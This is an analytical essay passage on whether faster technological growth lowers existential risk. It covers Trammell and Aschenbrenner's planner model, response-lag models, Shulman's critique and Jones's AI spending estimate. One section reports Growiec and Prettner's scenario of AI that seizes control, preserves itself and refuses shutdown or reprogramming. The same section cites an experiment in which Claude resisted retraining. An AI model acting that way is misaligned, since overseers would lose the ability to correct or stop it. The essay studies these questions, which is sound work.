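The higher threshold also applies only after mitigation has begun. Before then, the planner gives up nothing, a brief acceleration leaves x at 1, and the threshold remains 1. The simulation places the present about 25 years before mitigation starts. On that timeline, a brief acceleration today would still raise risk if the danger came from development and ζ were above 1.

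A higher γ lowers the threshold, even though high curvature makes survival possible. This is because the welfare loss from further cuts to consumption rises quickly when γ is high. The planner then needs only a small cut to bring that loss into line with the value of added safety, so policy responds less to a rise in speed. For values of γ up to 2, which are standard in macroeconomics, the condition holds across most of the cases that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider.

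The result also depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Suppose two risky experiments can run in the same year or one after the other, and halving the danger of each requires people to halve their consumption while it is under way. If the experiments run together, people halve their consumption for one year. If they run in sequence, people must do so for two. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens is roughly this kind of measure because one system covers every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

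Some AI safety work, such as a method for detecting deception, could protect many models, and in Gan's framework, safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model. But evaluators must test each new model separately, so if five companies release models in one month, five sets of tests are needed. The more AI safety depends on work that must be repeated for each model, the less a planner can gain by letting projects run at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the advantage of shared protection, and they do not present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

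### What "optimal" assumes

The planner decides for the whole world, so no country can leave others to pay for its safety. Countries also don't have to fear falling behind a rival, which was Carl Shulman's concern in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's forum post.

The planner also knows how dangerous each level of technology is and how much a given sacrifice will improve safety. If the planner instead believes the hazard rate is half its true size, mitigation in the simulation starts about 20 years late, and the hazard rate afterward is roughly 70 percent higher than it should be. The hazard rate still declines at the same long-run rate, so lasting survival remains possible. An error of constant size therefore makes the outcome worse but does not reverse the argument. A government that completely missed a new kind of danger would do much more harm.

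The model also lets the planner respond immediately. When technology jumps ahead by ten years, the planner can adopt the safety policy that suits the new level on the same day, without passing a law, training inspectors or waiting for evidence. Everyone complies, because the variable x describes what people actually do, so the model excludes companies that hide a dangerous project or move it to another country.

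Finally, the planner can count on future planners to do the same, so the value of the future, v, already includes the benefit of all the precautions they will take. This is a lot to expect of them when the simulated society must eventually give up most of what it could consume, even though it remains far richer than people are now.

The essential assumption is that the policy response keeps growing stronger as society becomes richer and its technology more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example where safety measures follow a fixed schedule instead, acceleration destroys the chance of survival. Neither impatience nor a constant error about the danger, however, prevents the hazard rate from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that the benefit of faster growth applies to a policy regime that "will eventually equate" the value of consumption with the value of safety, even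 if it doesn't do so yet.

### Objections to the model's structure

Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes David Thorstad's three objections to the Kuznets curve argument, though Thorstad considers it the best case for believing in a time of perils. One objection is that danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from producing consumption goods, while the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows as people become better able to make and distribute biological materials, whether or not they consume more.

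Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to the objection. In the 2024 version, technology enters the hazard rate directly through A^α, which answers the objection as stated. But the new model still assumes that people can always reduce the danger by using less of what technology offers. That assumption is reasonable for a weapon that a government can choose not to build, but less so for knowledge that a small group could use in secret after everyone else had agreed not to.

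Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety would be enough to control the risks. He uses Toby Ord's example of asteroid defence. Existing technology can reduce the danger of an impact only a little. Reducing it further would require technology to deflect asteroids, but mining companies and armed forces would probably use that technology too, which could increase the danger.

In the 2024 model, this depends on whether β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer no measurement showing that it is, but they explain that if it were not, catastrophe would be unavoidable at any speed of growth. Someone who is unsure whether β is greater than α can therefore still favour faster growth, since it helps if β is greater and makes no difference to long-run survival otherwise, though it may bring the unavoidable catastrophe forward.

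Thorstad's remaining objection is that people may not behave optimally even if the model describes optimal behaviour correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this as a limit on their result.

The exponents may also change over time. Perhaps today's safety tools are weak, so that β is now smaller than α, but later tools will be much better. An economist who measured both exponents today would then wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. An economist could also make the opposite error by concluding from pandemic monitoring and nuclear treaties that spending improves safety effectively, when extra spending might do little to control an AI system that nobody understands. We can learn little from existing hazards about the exponents for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

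Some conclusions are more sensitive than others to changes in the exponents. The steady decline in the hazard rate and the 65 percent probability of survival both depend on the particular formula. The finding that acceleration lowers X under optimal policy is more general, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a version of it in an appendix without relying on that formula. But this finding covers only state risk and acceleration that affects all technologies together.

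Neither Thorstad's discussion nor the planner model covers the outcome McAleese hopes for, in which AI ends the time of perils. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but he sets the idea aside as too complicated for his paper. A reader of Harris's summary complained that this idea is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. If those people are right, a single successful invention could lower the hazard rate, and the gradual effect of wealth on government policy would matter much less.

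### Strict rules on use, fast progress in technology

The planner model largely supports strict regulation, although it is sometimes cited in favour of deregulation. In the model, growth makes people willing to give up consumption for safety, but the planner still has to require the safety measures. 2PM's summary, "growth builds its own seatbelts", leaves out the planner's role. The requirements become so strict that people eventually forgo most of the consumption that technology makes possible.

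Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that some opponents of heavy AI regulation, such as the investor Marc Andreessen in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, seem to believe that x should never be far below 1. They write that if this is true, it is not for any reason in their paper.

The simulated planner would probably take precautions beyond those in some current proposals for AI. The AI Futures Project, whose proposals Gan studies, gives the example of a legal limit on existential risk of 1 percent per month for each company. That is more than forty times the hazard rate at which the planner would start to give up consumption today.

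Trammell and Aschenbrenner oppose slowing technology as a whole to achieve safety. They favour well-targeted measures that do little to slow broad technological progress. Such measures are easy to find in their model, because lowering x reduces consumption but does not affect the growth of A. The planner can ban the use of a dangerous invention while research continues at full speed.

With AI, it is harder to restrict use without affecting development. A company barred from selling its strongest models would lose revenue that could have paid for the next ones, so strict rules on use would probably slow development too. If training a model is itself dangerous, as in Gan's framework, rules that apply only after training can't prevent that danger. An optimal planner might then have to limit development directly, even if faster progress in most other technologies made the world safer.

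## How a slow or unresponsive government reverses the result

The optimal planner adopts safety policy earlier when technology arrives earlier. But if a government needs the same number of years to protect people however fast technology moves, faster progress can raise the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

### Safety that improves by the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safety measures on a fixed schedule shows how this happens. The hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by x, which here stands for all the policies and tools that keep people safe. A lower x means better protection. It improves with the date and does not depend on technology at all:

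x = (1 + t)^(-2)

After one year, a given technology is a quarter as dangerous as it was at the start, and after nine years it is a hundredth as dangerous. Meanwhile, technology grows as

A = (1 + t)^k

where a higher k means faster progress. If we multiply the hazard rate by a coefficient of 0.1, so that it starts at 10 percent a year, cumulative risk is

X = 0.1 · ∫ (1 + t)^(k-2) dt = 0.1 / (1 - k)

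as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, X is 0.2 and the probability of survival is 82 percent. If k is 0.8, X is 0.5 and the probability falls to 61 percent. If k is 1 or more, X is infinite, and civilization has no chance of lasting.

This can happen even if the hazard rate never rises. If k is 1.5, the rate falls every year and reaches about 1 percent after a century. People in that world would see it become steadily safer, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

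In this case, permanent stagnation gives the highest probability of survival of any growth path, 90 percent, because protection keeps improving even if technology doesn't. If the hazard rate depended only on technology, stagnation would make catastrophe certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce the example to show what can go wrong when some safety measures don't keep up with an acceleration, and they cite it again in their conclusion as a warning about policy that isn't optimal. Both readings depend on the assumption that the date determines the level of protection. We can check this by changing only that assumption. When k is 0.5, the formula x = A^(-4) gives the same protection on every date as the original, but it makes protection depend on technology. Protection differs between the two versions only if the speed of progress changes.

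| Speed of progress, k | Survival if protection follows the calendar | Survival if protection follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 95% |

A one-off leap in technology can also raise or lower the probability of survival. If technology jumps at the start to where it would have been ten years later, and then continues from there, the probability of survival falls from 82 to 68 percent when protection follows the calendar, but rises to 94 percent when protection follows technology.

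Historical evidence may not reveal which formula is closer to the truth. If technology and safety have both improved at a steady pace, both formulas could fit the record equally well. To tell them apart, we would need to know what happened to safety policy when technology sped up or slowed down.

### A response that arrives late

Most governments react to new technology, but with a delay. The response lag is the time between when action is warranted and when effective policy is in force. A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how this lag interacts with the speed of progress.

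Technology grows in a straight line at speed s, so A = st, and the hazard rate is hA, where h is a constant. Action becomes warranted when technology reaches a trigger level, M. The government's policy takes effect L years later and removes the hazard completely. Technology takes M/s years to reach the trigger, so the danger lasts for M/s + L years in total. Since the hazard rate rises in a straight line from zero, cumulative risk is the area of a triangle:

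X = (hs/2) · (M/s + L)² = (h/2) · (M²/s + 2ML + sL²)

The M²/s term is the danger from the years before the trigger, and it shrinks as progress speeds up. The 2ML term is the danger of living with trigger-level technology for L years, and it doesn't depend on speed. The sL² term is the extra danger from technology that arrives while the government is still preparing, and it grows with speed.

The total is lowest when s = M/L, the speed at which technology reaches the trigger in exactly L years. A small acceleration therefore lowers risk only if reaching the trigger takes longer than the response lag. The table shows the chance of catastrophe when h is 0.001 and M is 10.

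| Response lag | Speed 0.5 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 14.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| 20 years | 33.0% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 63.7% |

With a 5-year lag, doubling the speed from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10.6 to 9.5 percent. With a 20-year lag, the same change raises it from 36.2 to 46.5 percent. Acceleration still brings effective policy sooner, in year 25 instead of year 30, the benefit Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize. But by then technology has reached level 50 instead of level 30, and the hazard rate has peaked at 5 percent a year instead of 3.

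For large accelerations to lower risk, the lag must be even shorter. Doubling the speed lowers risk only if technology would otherwise have taken at least 1.4 times as long as the lag to reach the trigger. For a tenfold increase in speed, it would have to have taken at least 3.2 times as long.

The timing of the acceleration also matters. With a 20-year lag and an original speed of 1, doubling the speed only until the trigger lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 36.2 to 34.6 percent. Doubling it only after the trigger raises the chance to 47.8 percent. Halving the speed after the trigger lowers it to 29.5 percent, and halting progress from the trigger until the policy takes effect lowers it to 22.1 percent. So if action is already warranted, faster progress can only add to the danger until effective policy arrives. (Slowing down during the lag requires someone who can do so before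 the government's main policy is ready, such as the developers themselves.)

The lag model still does not support permanent stagnation. If technology stopped at level 5, the government would never act, and the hazard rate would stay at 0.5 percent a year forever. The best speed is always positive, which agrees with the abstract of the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. It is four times higher with a 5-year lag than with a 20-year lag.

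If technology grows by a steady percentage instead of in a straight line, a shorter lag can be enough for acceleration to raise risk. When the technology starts far below the trigger, acceleration raises risk if the lag is longer than about 1.4 times the technology's doubling time. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If danger grew in proportion to compute, which nobody has shown, a lag of nine months would be long enough for further acceleration to raise risk.

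### Weak responses

In the lag model, the policy arrives late but then solves the problem permanently. Suppose instead that it removes only 90 percent of the hazard and the government never tightens it. The remaining danger then grows as technology advances. With a 5-year lag, the chance of catastrophe in the first century after the policy takes effect is about 48 percent at the original speed and 70 percent at double speed. Catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed, but acceleration makes it happen sooner.

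This is worse than always underestimating the danger by half, because a planner who does that still keeps tightening policy as technology advances.

Even a government that tightens policy with every advance may not tighten it enough. Suppose protection in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example improves partly with time and partly with technology. Acceleration then lowers the hazard rate only if doubling technology on a given date cuts x by more than half. If it cuts x by less than half, acceleration raises the hazard rate on every later date.

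Faster development can still reduce risk under a weak government if technology eventually provides a remedy that the government cannot, like the technological solutions in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised version. A weak policy might hold the hazard rate at 0.5 percent a year until someone invents such a solution. If the invention arrives after 20 years instead of 40, X falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This works only if the policy keeps the hazard rate from rising in the meantime and the solution is cheap or attractive enough that people adopt it without much government help.

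### Waiting for an accident

A government might also wait for a visible accident before it acts. Suppose that survivable accidents are ten times as common as existential catastrophes at every level of technology, and that both become more frequent as technology advances. Faster progress then brings both sooner, but the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first accident is 1 in 11 at any speed.

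Acceleration therefore loses its benefit in the years before the government starts to respond. It still adds danger during the lag that follows, because the accident tends to happen when technology is more advanced, and progress is faster from then on. With this kind of government, acceleration raises total risk if there is any lag.

The result is worse if early systems mostly cause accidents that people can survive while later ones are more likely to cause catastrophes. A fast path spends less time with the early systems, whose accidents can serve as warnings. If early systems have a 5 percent chance per year of causing an informative accident, the chance of at least one warning is 63 percent over 20 years but only 39 percent over 10.

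An accident could also prompt a government to act sooner than it would have based on its own analysis, or to pass a law in months instead of years. This faster response would make the world safer at any given speed of AI development, and the shorter lag would reduce the harm from acceleration. But it would not restore the benefit of reaching the trigger sooner, because the government is waiting for an accident rather than a level of technology.

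### Responding after control is lost

The economists Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which governments never respond in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They study transformative AI, which can perform every economically valuable task better than people can. They expect such AI to take over important decisions, partly because anyone who keeps slower human decision-makers in charge will lose ground to competitors. They also expect AI systems to seek resources and preserve themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They argue that once an AI is in control, it won't let people switch it off or reprogram it.

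In one scenario, the AI starts with goals compatible with human welfare. Rapid growth then has unforeseen side effects, such as pollutants whose dangers become apparent only later, or psychological harm from living in an automated world. The hazard rate rises with consumption.

Growiec and Prettner expect that if people were still in charge, they would notice the danger and spend more on safety, producing the existential risk Kuznets curve. They expect the same of a corrigible AI, one whose goals can change in response to new information. But if the AI's values lock in before anyone recognizes the danger, it may never take precautions, in which case extinction is eventually certain.

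In one version of this scenario, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

√(π / (2εg))

where ε is the strength of the link between consumption and danger. Doubling the growth rate shortens this lifespan by 29 percent. For example, if ε is 0.001, humanity lasts 177 years on average at 5 percent growth and 63 years at 40 percent, the lowest and highest rates that Growiec and Prettner consider. Their case is mathematically the same as the lag model with an infinite lag, because the hazard rate rises in a straight line and nobody ever removes it. They also examine a version in which the hazard rate levels off below a ceiling. Extinction is still certain, but faster growth makes less difference once the hazard rate is near the ceiling.

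These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI's values lock in. Growiec and Prettner argue that a system pursuing its present goals would resist any change to them, and they cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude did this. The experiment is some evidence that AI systems can resist correction, but a model that resists retraining while its developers still control it is very different from one that nobody can ever correct. An optimal government would also avoid this situation, because with the preferences that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, a planner who foresaw the rising hazard rate would never develop the AI.

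Even a small chance of losing control could change the earlier results, because it gives the government a deadline. Suppose that policy in the lag model works only if it takes effect before technology reaches level 18. With a 5-year lag and a speed of 1, it takes effect in time, at level 15. At a speed of 2, it takes effect at level 20, which is too late. Doubling the speed, which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10.6 to 9.5 percent without the deadline, now makes catastrophe certain.

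### How severe and lasting the failure must be

The lag model is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that slowing down is safer only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough", but the failure the model requires may be quite ordinary. The government in the model always responds, and its policy eventually removes all danger. Its only failure is that it takes longer to respond than technology took to reach the point that triggers the response.

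How long a government must lag before acceleration becomes harmful depends on how long the technology takes to reach the trigger. With an eight-year lag, a small acceleration can still help if the technology takes 30 years to reach the trigger, but not if it takes five. If the technology has already passed the trigger, any remaining lag makes acceleration harmful in this model.

However, the lag model leaves out any danger that remains after the policy takes effect, which could be large. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the years after the hazard rate peaks contribute about 0.40 to X. Suppose we add 0.40 of later risk to the lag model and assume that doubling the speed of progress halves this later risk. With a 20-year lag, doubling the speed then lowers the total chance of catastrophe slightly, from 57.3 to 56.2 percent. At the original speed, a small acceleration now helps for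 lags of up to 30 years, rather than 10.

So Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim is much stronger if most of the danger lies in the distant future, but only if the acceleration lasts. Suppose progress in the same example runs at double speed until the policy takes effect in year 25, then returns to normal. The faster progress adds 0.175 to X before the policy takes effect. It also skips 20 years of later risk, but that would remove only about 0.04 from X even at the peak hazard rate in their simulation.

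## Why real governments depart from the optimum

In the models, a late or weak policy does the same damage whatever its cause, but the cause determines whether a richer society ends up safer. Carl Shulman described the main causes in a 2020 comment under *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's paper. He objected that the paper treats policy on existential risk as a single decision in which the whole world weighs consumption against danger, which he described as "assuming away approximately all of the problem".

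Shulman suggests using the model to calculate how much society should spend on detonating nuclear bombs in war. A planner deciding for everyone would spend nothing and have no arsenals. In November 2020, another reader copied this objection into the discussion of Aschenbrenner's forum post and added that such a simple model probably shouldn't influence people's beliefs much. The post Shulman was answering already included the caveats that society is probably far from the optimum and that the model describes a "best case" for coordination.

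Shulman argues that real policy falls short of the optimum because most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other countries, politicians care about their terms of office, each voter has only a tiny share of the stakes, and governments fear their rivals.

### Harm that falls on other countries

Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people an existential catastrophe would kill, so most of the people its precautions protect live abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens ignores the benefit to everyone else, though its country bears the full cost.

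We can get a rough idea of the damage from the planner's rule, C^(1-γ) = β · δ · v. Suppose that n equal countries decide separately, and that the hazard rate depends equally on what each of them gives up. If one country lets its people consume 1 percent more, the world's hazard rate rises by only β/n percent. Each country therefore gives up consumption only until

C^(1-γ) = β · δ · v / n

With the numbers from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation and v unchanged, four such countries would start making sacrifices about 45 years later than a single planner. From then on, they would accept a hazard rate about three times the planner's at any given level of technology.

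National selfishness makes the world more dangerous in this extension of the model, but the hazard rate would still fall by about 0.4 percent a year in the long run, because each country would value safety more as it grew richer. The hazard rate would stop falling if the number of separate decision-makers kept growing, doubling about every 140 years. This is a problem for any dangerous technology that becomes cheap enough to spread.

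Climate policy fits this account fairly well. Shulman says that a world acting as one would spend vastly more on renewable energy research. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy costs more than it is worth to any single nation, but is worthwhile for a coalition that agrees to share the effort. They also note that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major moral priority in about six decades. Many countries became much richer in that time, so the history is at least compatible with a weak link between wealth and safety.

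### Politicians and voters

Short terms of office most discourage precautions whose benefits take years to appear. A politician who builds a network to detect new pathogens has to fund it now, but a successor may get the credit. Politicians are therefore tempted to wait until the danger is close enough to affect the next election. Greater wealth doesn't lengthen terms, so this problem can persist as a society grows richer. Short terms thus lengthen the response lag, which makes acceleration more likely to raise risk.

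A richer person will pay more for a safer car because the purchase protects the buyer, but that person's vote or donation has almost no effect on whether the government funds a vaccine programme, however rich they become. Shulman and Thornley add that many people struggle to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe could be, which gives politicians little reason to campaign on preventing one. Willingness to pay for safety could therefore rise for decades with little effect on policy.

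A government might instead spend a fixed share of national income on safety out of habit. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* notes that in Aschenbrenner's model this can make an eventual catastrophe inevitable in cases where optimal spending would leave some chance of survival.

Pandemic preparation is a good test of these domestic failures because a country gains so much from protecting itself. Shulman argues that a rational planner would have learned enough from earlier coronaviruses such as SARS to stop Covid-19. The United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Covid-19 then killed more than 1.2 million Americans and, by one estimate, cost the country $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley calculate that, at that cost, reducing the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Yet a 2022 pandemic bill contained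 only about $2 billion in new spending on prevention, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act.

That calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations, so governments' indifference to them can't explain the shortfall. The experience is also evidence that a visible accident won't make governments act quickly.

Shulman blames poor judgement as well as poor incentives. He says that US coronavirus policy predictably failed even to help the people in office win re-election, so politicians' self-interest can't fully explain it. He also thinks governments make too little use of systematic forecasting.

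### Fear of rivals

The failures above leave a government with too little safety. Rivalry can also give it a reason to create danger, and as Shulman warned, wealth doesn't remove that reason. A richer country can spend more on weapons and risky technology. In reply to Shulman, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*'s main author suggested including this spending in the model by making danger rise more steeply with consumption. If danger rose steeply enough, wealth would no longer make the world safer.

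Nuclear arsenals are the clearest example. The United States and Russia are much richer than in 1949, but both still keep weapons that could kill billions of people. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between the two countries is 0.38 percent a year. They also mention that leaders can have selfish reasons for brinkmanship, so the domestic failures make the rivalry more dangerous.

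Another participant in the 2020 discussion thought that Shulman overrated arms races, and worried somewhat more about companies and regulators tolerating mistakes in AI or biotechnology for the sake of profit. They also thought that impatience mattered far more than national selfishness. The United States might be willing to pay ten times as much for safety if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, and many factors of ten more if it stopped discounting the future.

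Shulman replied that concern for the distant future also raises the stakes of conflict. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared long-lasting totalitarianism. He thought people alive today could achieve nearly all the benefits of safety by bargaining with each other, since the threat to their own lives would justify plenty of spending. If regulators were rational and there were no rival states, he expected strict rules against risking the world for small profits.

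The two positions are closer than they look because Shulman's confidence about profit-seeking companies depends on regulators judging the danger correctly, and his own example of coronavirus policy shows that they may not. But rivalry is the greater threat to the argument for growth, because an underfunded safety agency can still improve as a country becomes richer, while an arms race can use up the extra wealth.

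### How much governments underspend

Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government would spend on preventing catastrophes if it applied the cost-benefit rules it uses for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so it need not be existential.

Toby Ord estimates a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years. Combined with his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, this implies about a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe over that period, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

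Their proposed package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
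2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes the test, even on these cautious assumptions. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

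The result depends much more on the 0.1-point reduction than on the 1.85 percent, and that reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds.

Under their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small part of a 1.85 percent risk, but if the true risk this decade were only 0.1 percent, the package would have to remove more than half of it.

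The AI part of the estimate is especially uncertain. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures, but AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize. Nobody knows how much danger this money would remove. (Even so, it would be a large increase. They put existing spending at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate from 2020.)

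If these numbers are even roughly right, governments are neglecting measures that would benefit their own voters. They could therefore close some of the shortfall without an international agreement or greater concern for the distant future.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a far more demanding policy. The cheapest measures achieve much of the reduction, and later ones partly duplicate their effect. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other reduces it by only another 0.25.

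This is encouraging for the next decade, but less so for the centuries in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where lasting safety requires society to give up a growing share of what it could consume. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject a policy that burdens them heavily for the sake of future generations. Voters might accept similar burdens to save their own lives, but a government would have to keep persuading them for a very long time.

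### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending around 5 percent of GDP annually on measures that removed the whole risk.

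In Jones's model, a single decision-maker spends money for ten years to reduce a one-time danger at the end of that period. In the baseline case, the danger is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The March 2025 draft finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year, which lowers the danger to 0.67 percent.

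Jones then varies the assumptions across 10 million simulations. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year, the source of the figure in Leigh's lecture. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP is optimal in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing is optimal in 33 percent. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). That is nearly eight times the average yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, which also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

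However, the baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the danger by 0.33 percentage points. Jones's own valuation puts a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income, about a quarter of what the policy costs.

The draft appears to count all ten years of spending when calculating how much danger the money removes, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If we count the cost for all ten years and keep the other baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend nothing. This agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where the planner faces a similar hazard rate today and does not yet make sacrifices. Under the corrected calculation, spending becomes worthwhile when the danger exceeds about 2.4 percent,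 and at 5 percent the best policy is to spend about 8 percent of GDP a year.

The case for very large spending therefore requires AI to be several times more dangerous than in Jones's baseline, or safety measures to be cheaper. Either is possible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley choose measures they think are unusually cost-effective, whereas Jones assumes one general relationship between spending and safety.

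The decision-maker in Jones's model is also a planner. Jones acknowledges that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. But his model describes what society should spend rather than what a government would spend.

### Governments that add to the danger

Some opponents of AI regulation think governments would do worse than underspend. They argue that officials have strong incentives to seek short-term gains, build up military power and favour small, well-organized groups. Rules for private companies might then slow civilian AI while armed forces kept developing the most dangerous uses.

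Nuclear technology is a worrying precedent. Governments tightly regulated civilian nuclear power while they competed to build nuclear weapons. Strict regulation and slow civilian progress did not keep the world safe from those weapons.

Campaigns for safety can also produce laws that serve other purposes. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence threatens humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking about jobs. If legislators interpret such warnings this way, they may protect copyright holders or particular professions without reducing existential risk. Critics of the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law from 1970, think something similar happened to environmental protection. They say its lengthy reviews now obstruct solar and wind farms, while some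 oil and gas projects are exempt.

Supporters of AI regulation generally accept that it often goes wrong, but reply that doing nothing could be worse, much as a risky operation may be a dying patient's best chance. The strength of this reply depends on how great the danger would be without regulation. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 percent has good reason to gamble on an unreliable government, but the gamble looks worse at 10 percent, especially if government control of AI could itself lead to lasting tyranny.

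The two sides also disagree about whether companies are more farsighted than politicians. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect in later years, so its owners may care about a future beyond a politician's term. Similarly, a farmer about to retire has a reason not to ruin the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. But a share price reflects only what the owners would lose in an existential catastrophe, not what everyone else would lose.

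Some rules leave less room for abuse than others. For example, a requirement to publish the capabilities of unreleased AI systems would make secret projects harder without giving an agency many favours to hand out. If the main worry is that governments will build dangerous AI themselves, laws could restrict them as well as companies. Such laws would work only if the armed forces obeyed them, which is doubtful when they believe a rival is ahead.

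A harmful government doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for slowing down. If military use doubles the hazard rate at every level of technology, passing through those levels faster removes twice as much risk as it otherwise would, provided a safe level lies beyond them. But speed can also cause governments to behave harmfully, for instance if one country's rapid progress frightens another into releasing AI systems without testing them.

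### Half-alarmed governments

As a government learns more about AI, its policy may get worse before it gets better. A government that pays little attention to advanced AI has no reason to race toward it, and public worries about jobs, deepfakes and children's safety may even lead it to slow AI down. A fully alarmed government would see that an uncontrollable superintelligence is a threat no matter who builds it, and might seek an agreement with its rivals.

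A half-alarmed government recognizes that advanced AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, but doesn't take the possibility of losing control of it seriously. It therefore sees a rival's AI as the main threat and races to build its own first.

History only partly supports this argument. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Leaders knew how destructive the new weapons were, but the plan failed and an arms race followed. Even full alarm may therefore not lead to restraint if governments don't trust each other. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, so concern for national security can sometimes lead to restraint.

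After an accident, officials may restrict further development if they blame the AI system, but if they blame terrorists or a foreign government, they may decide that they need more powerful AI to defend themselves. In that case, the accident could shorten the response lag and still make the world more dangerous, because governments would respond by pursuing more powerful AI.

Whether faster progress makes this problem worse depends on how officials learn. If they become fully alarmed by seeing what new systems can do, faster progress moves them through the racing stage sooner. If they need years to train experts and build trust with rivals, faster progress gives them more dangerous technology while they are still racing. Governments also find it hard to abandon established programmes, so a race could continue after officials understand the danger.

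The table shows how each departure from the optimum affects the case for speed.

| Departure | Effect on safety policy | Effect on the case for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring harm to other countries | Policy starts later and stays weaker, but still tightens with wealth | Weakens it; can defeat it if the number of decision-makers keeps growing |
| Short terms of office | Governments postpone precautions that pay off slowly | Reverses it if the delay is longer than the approach to danger |
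| Voters' small stakes | Little of the public's willingness to pay reaches policy | Weakens it if policy still tightens enough; reverses it if policy stops responding |
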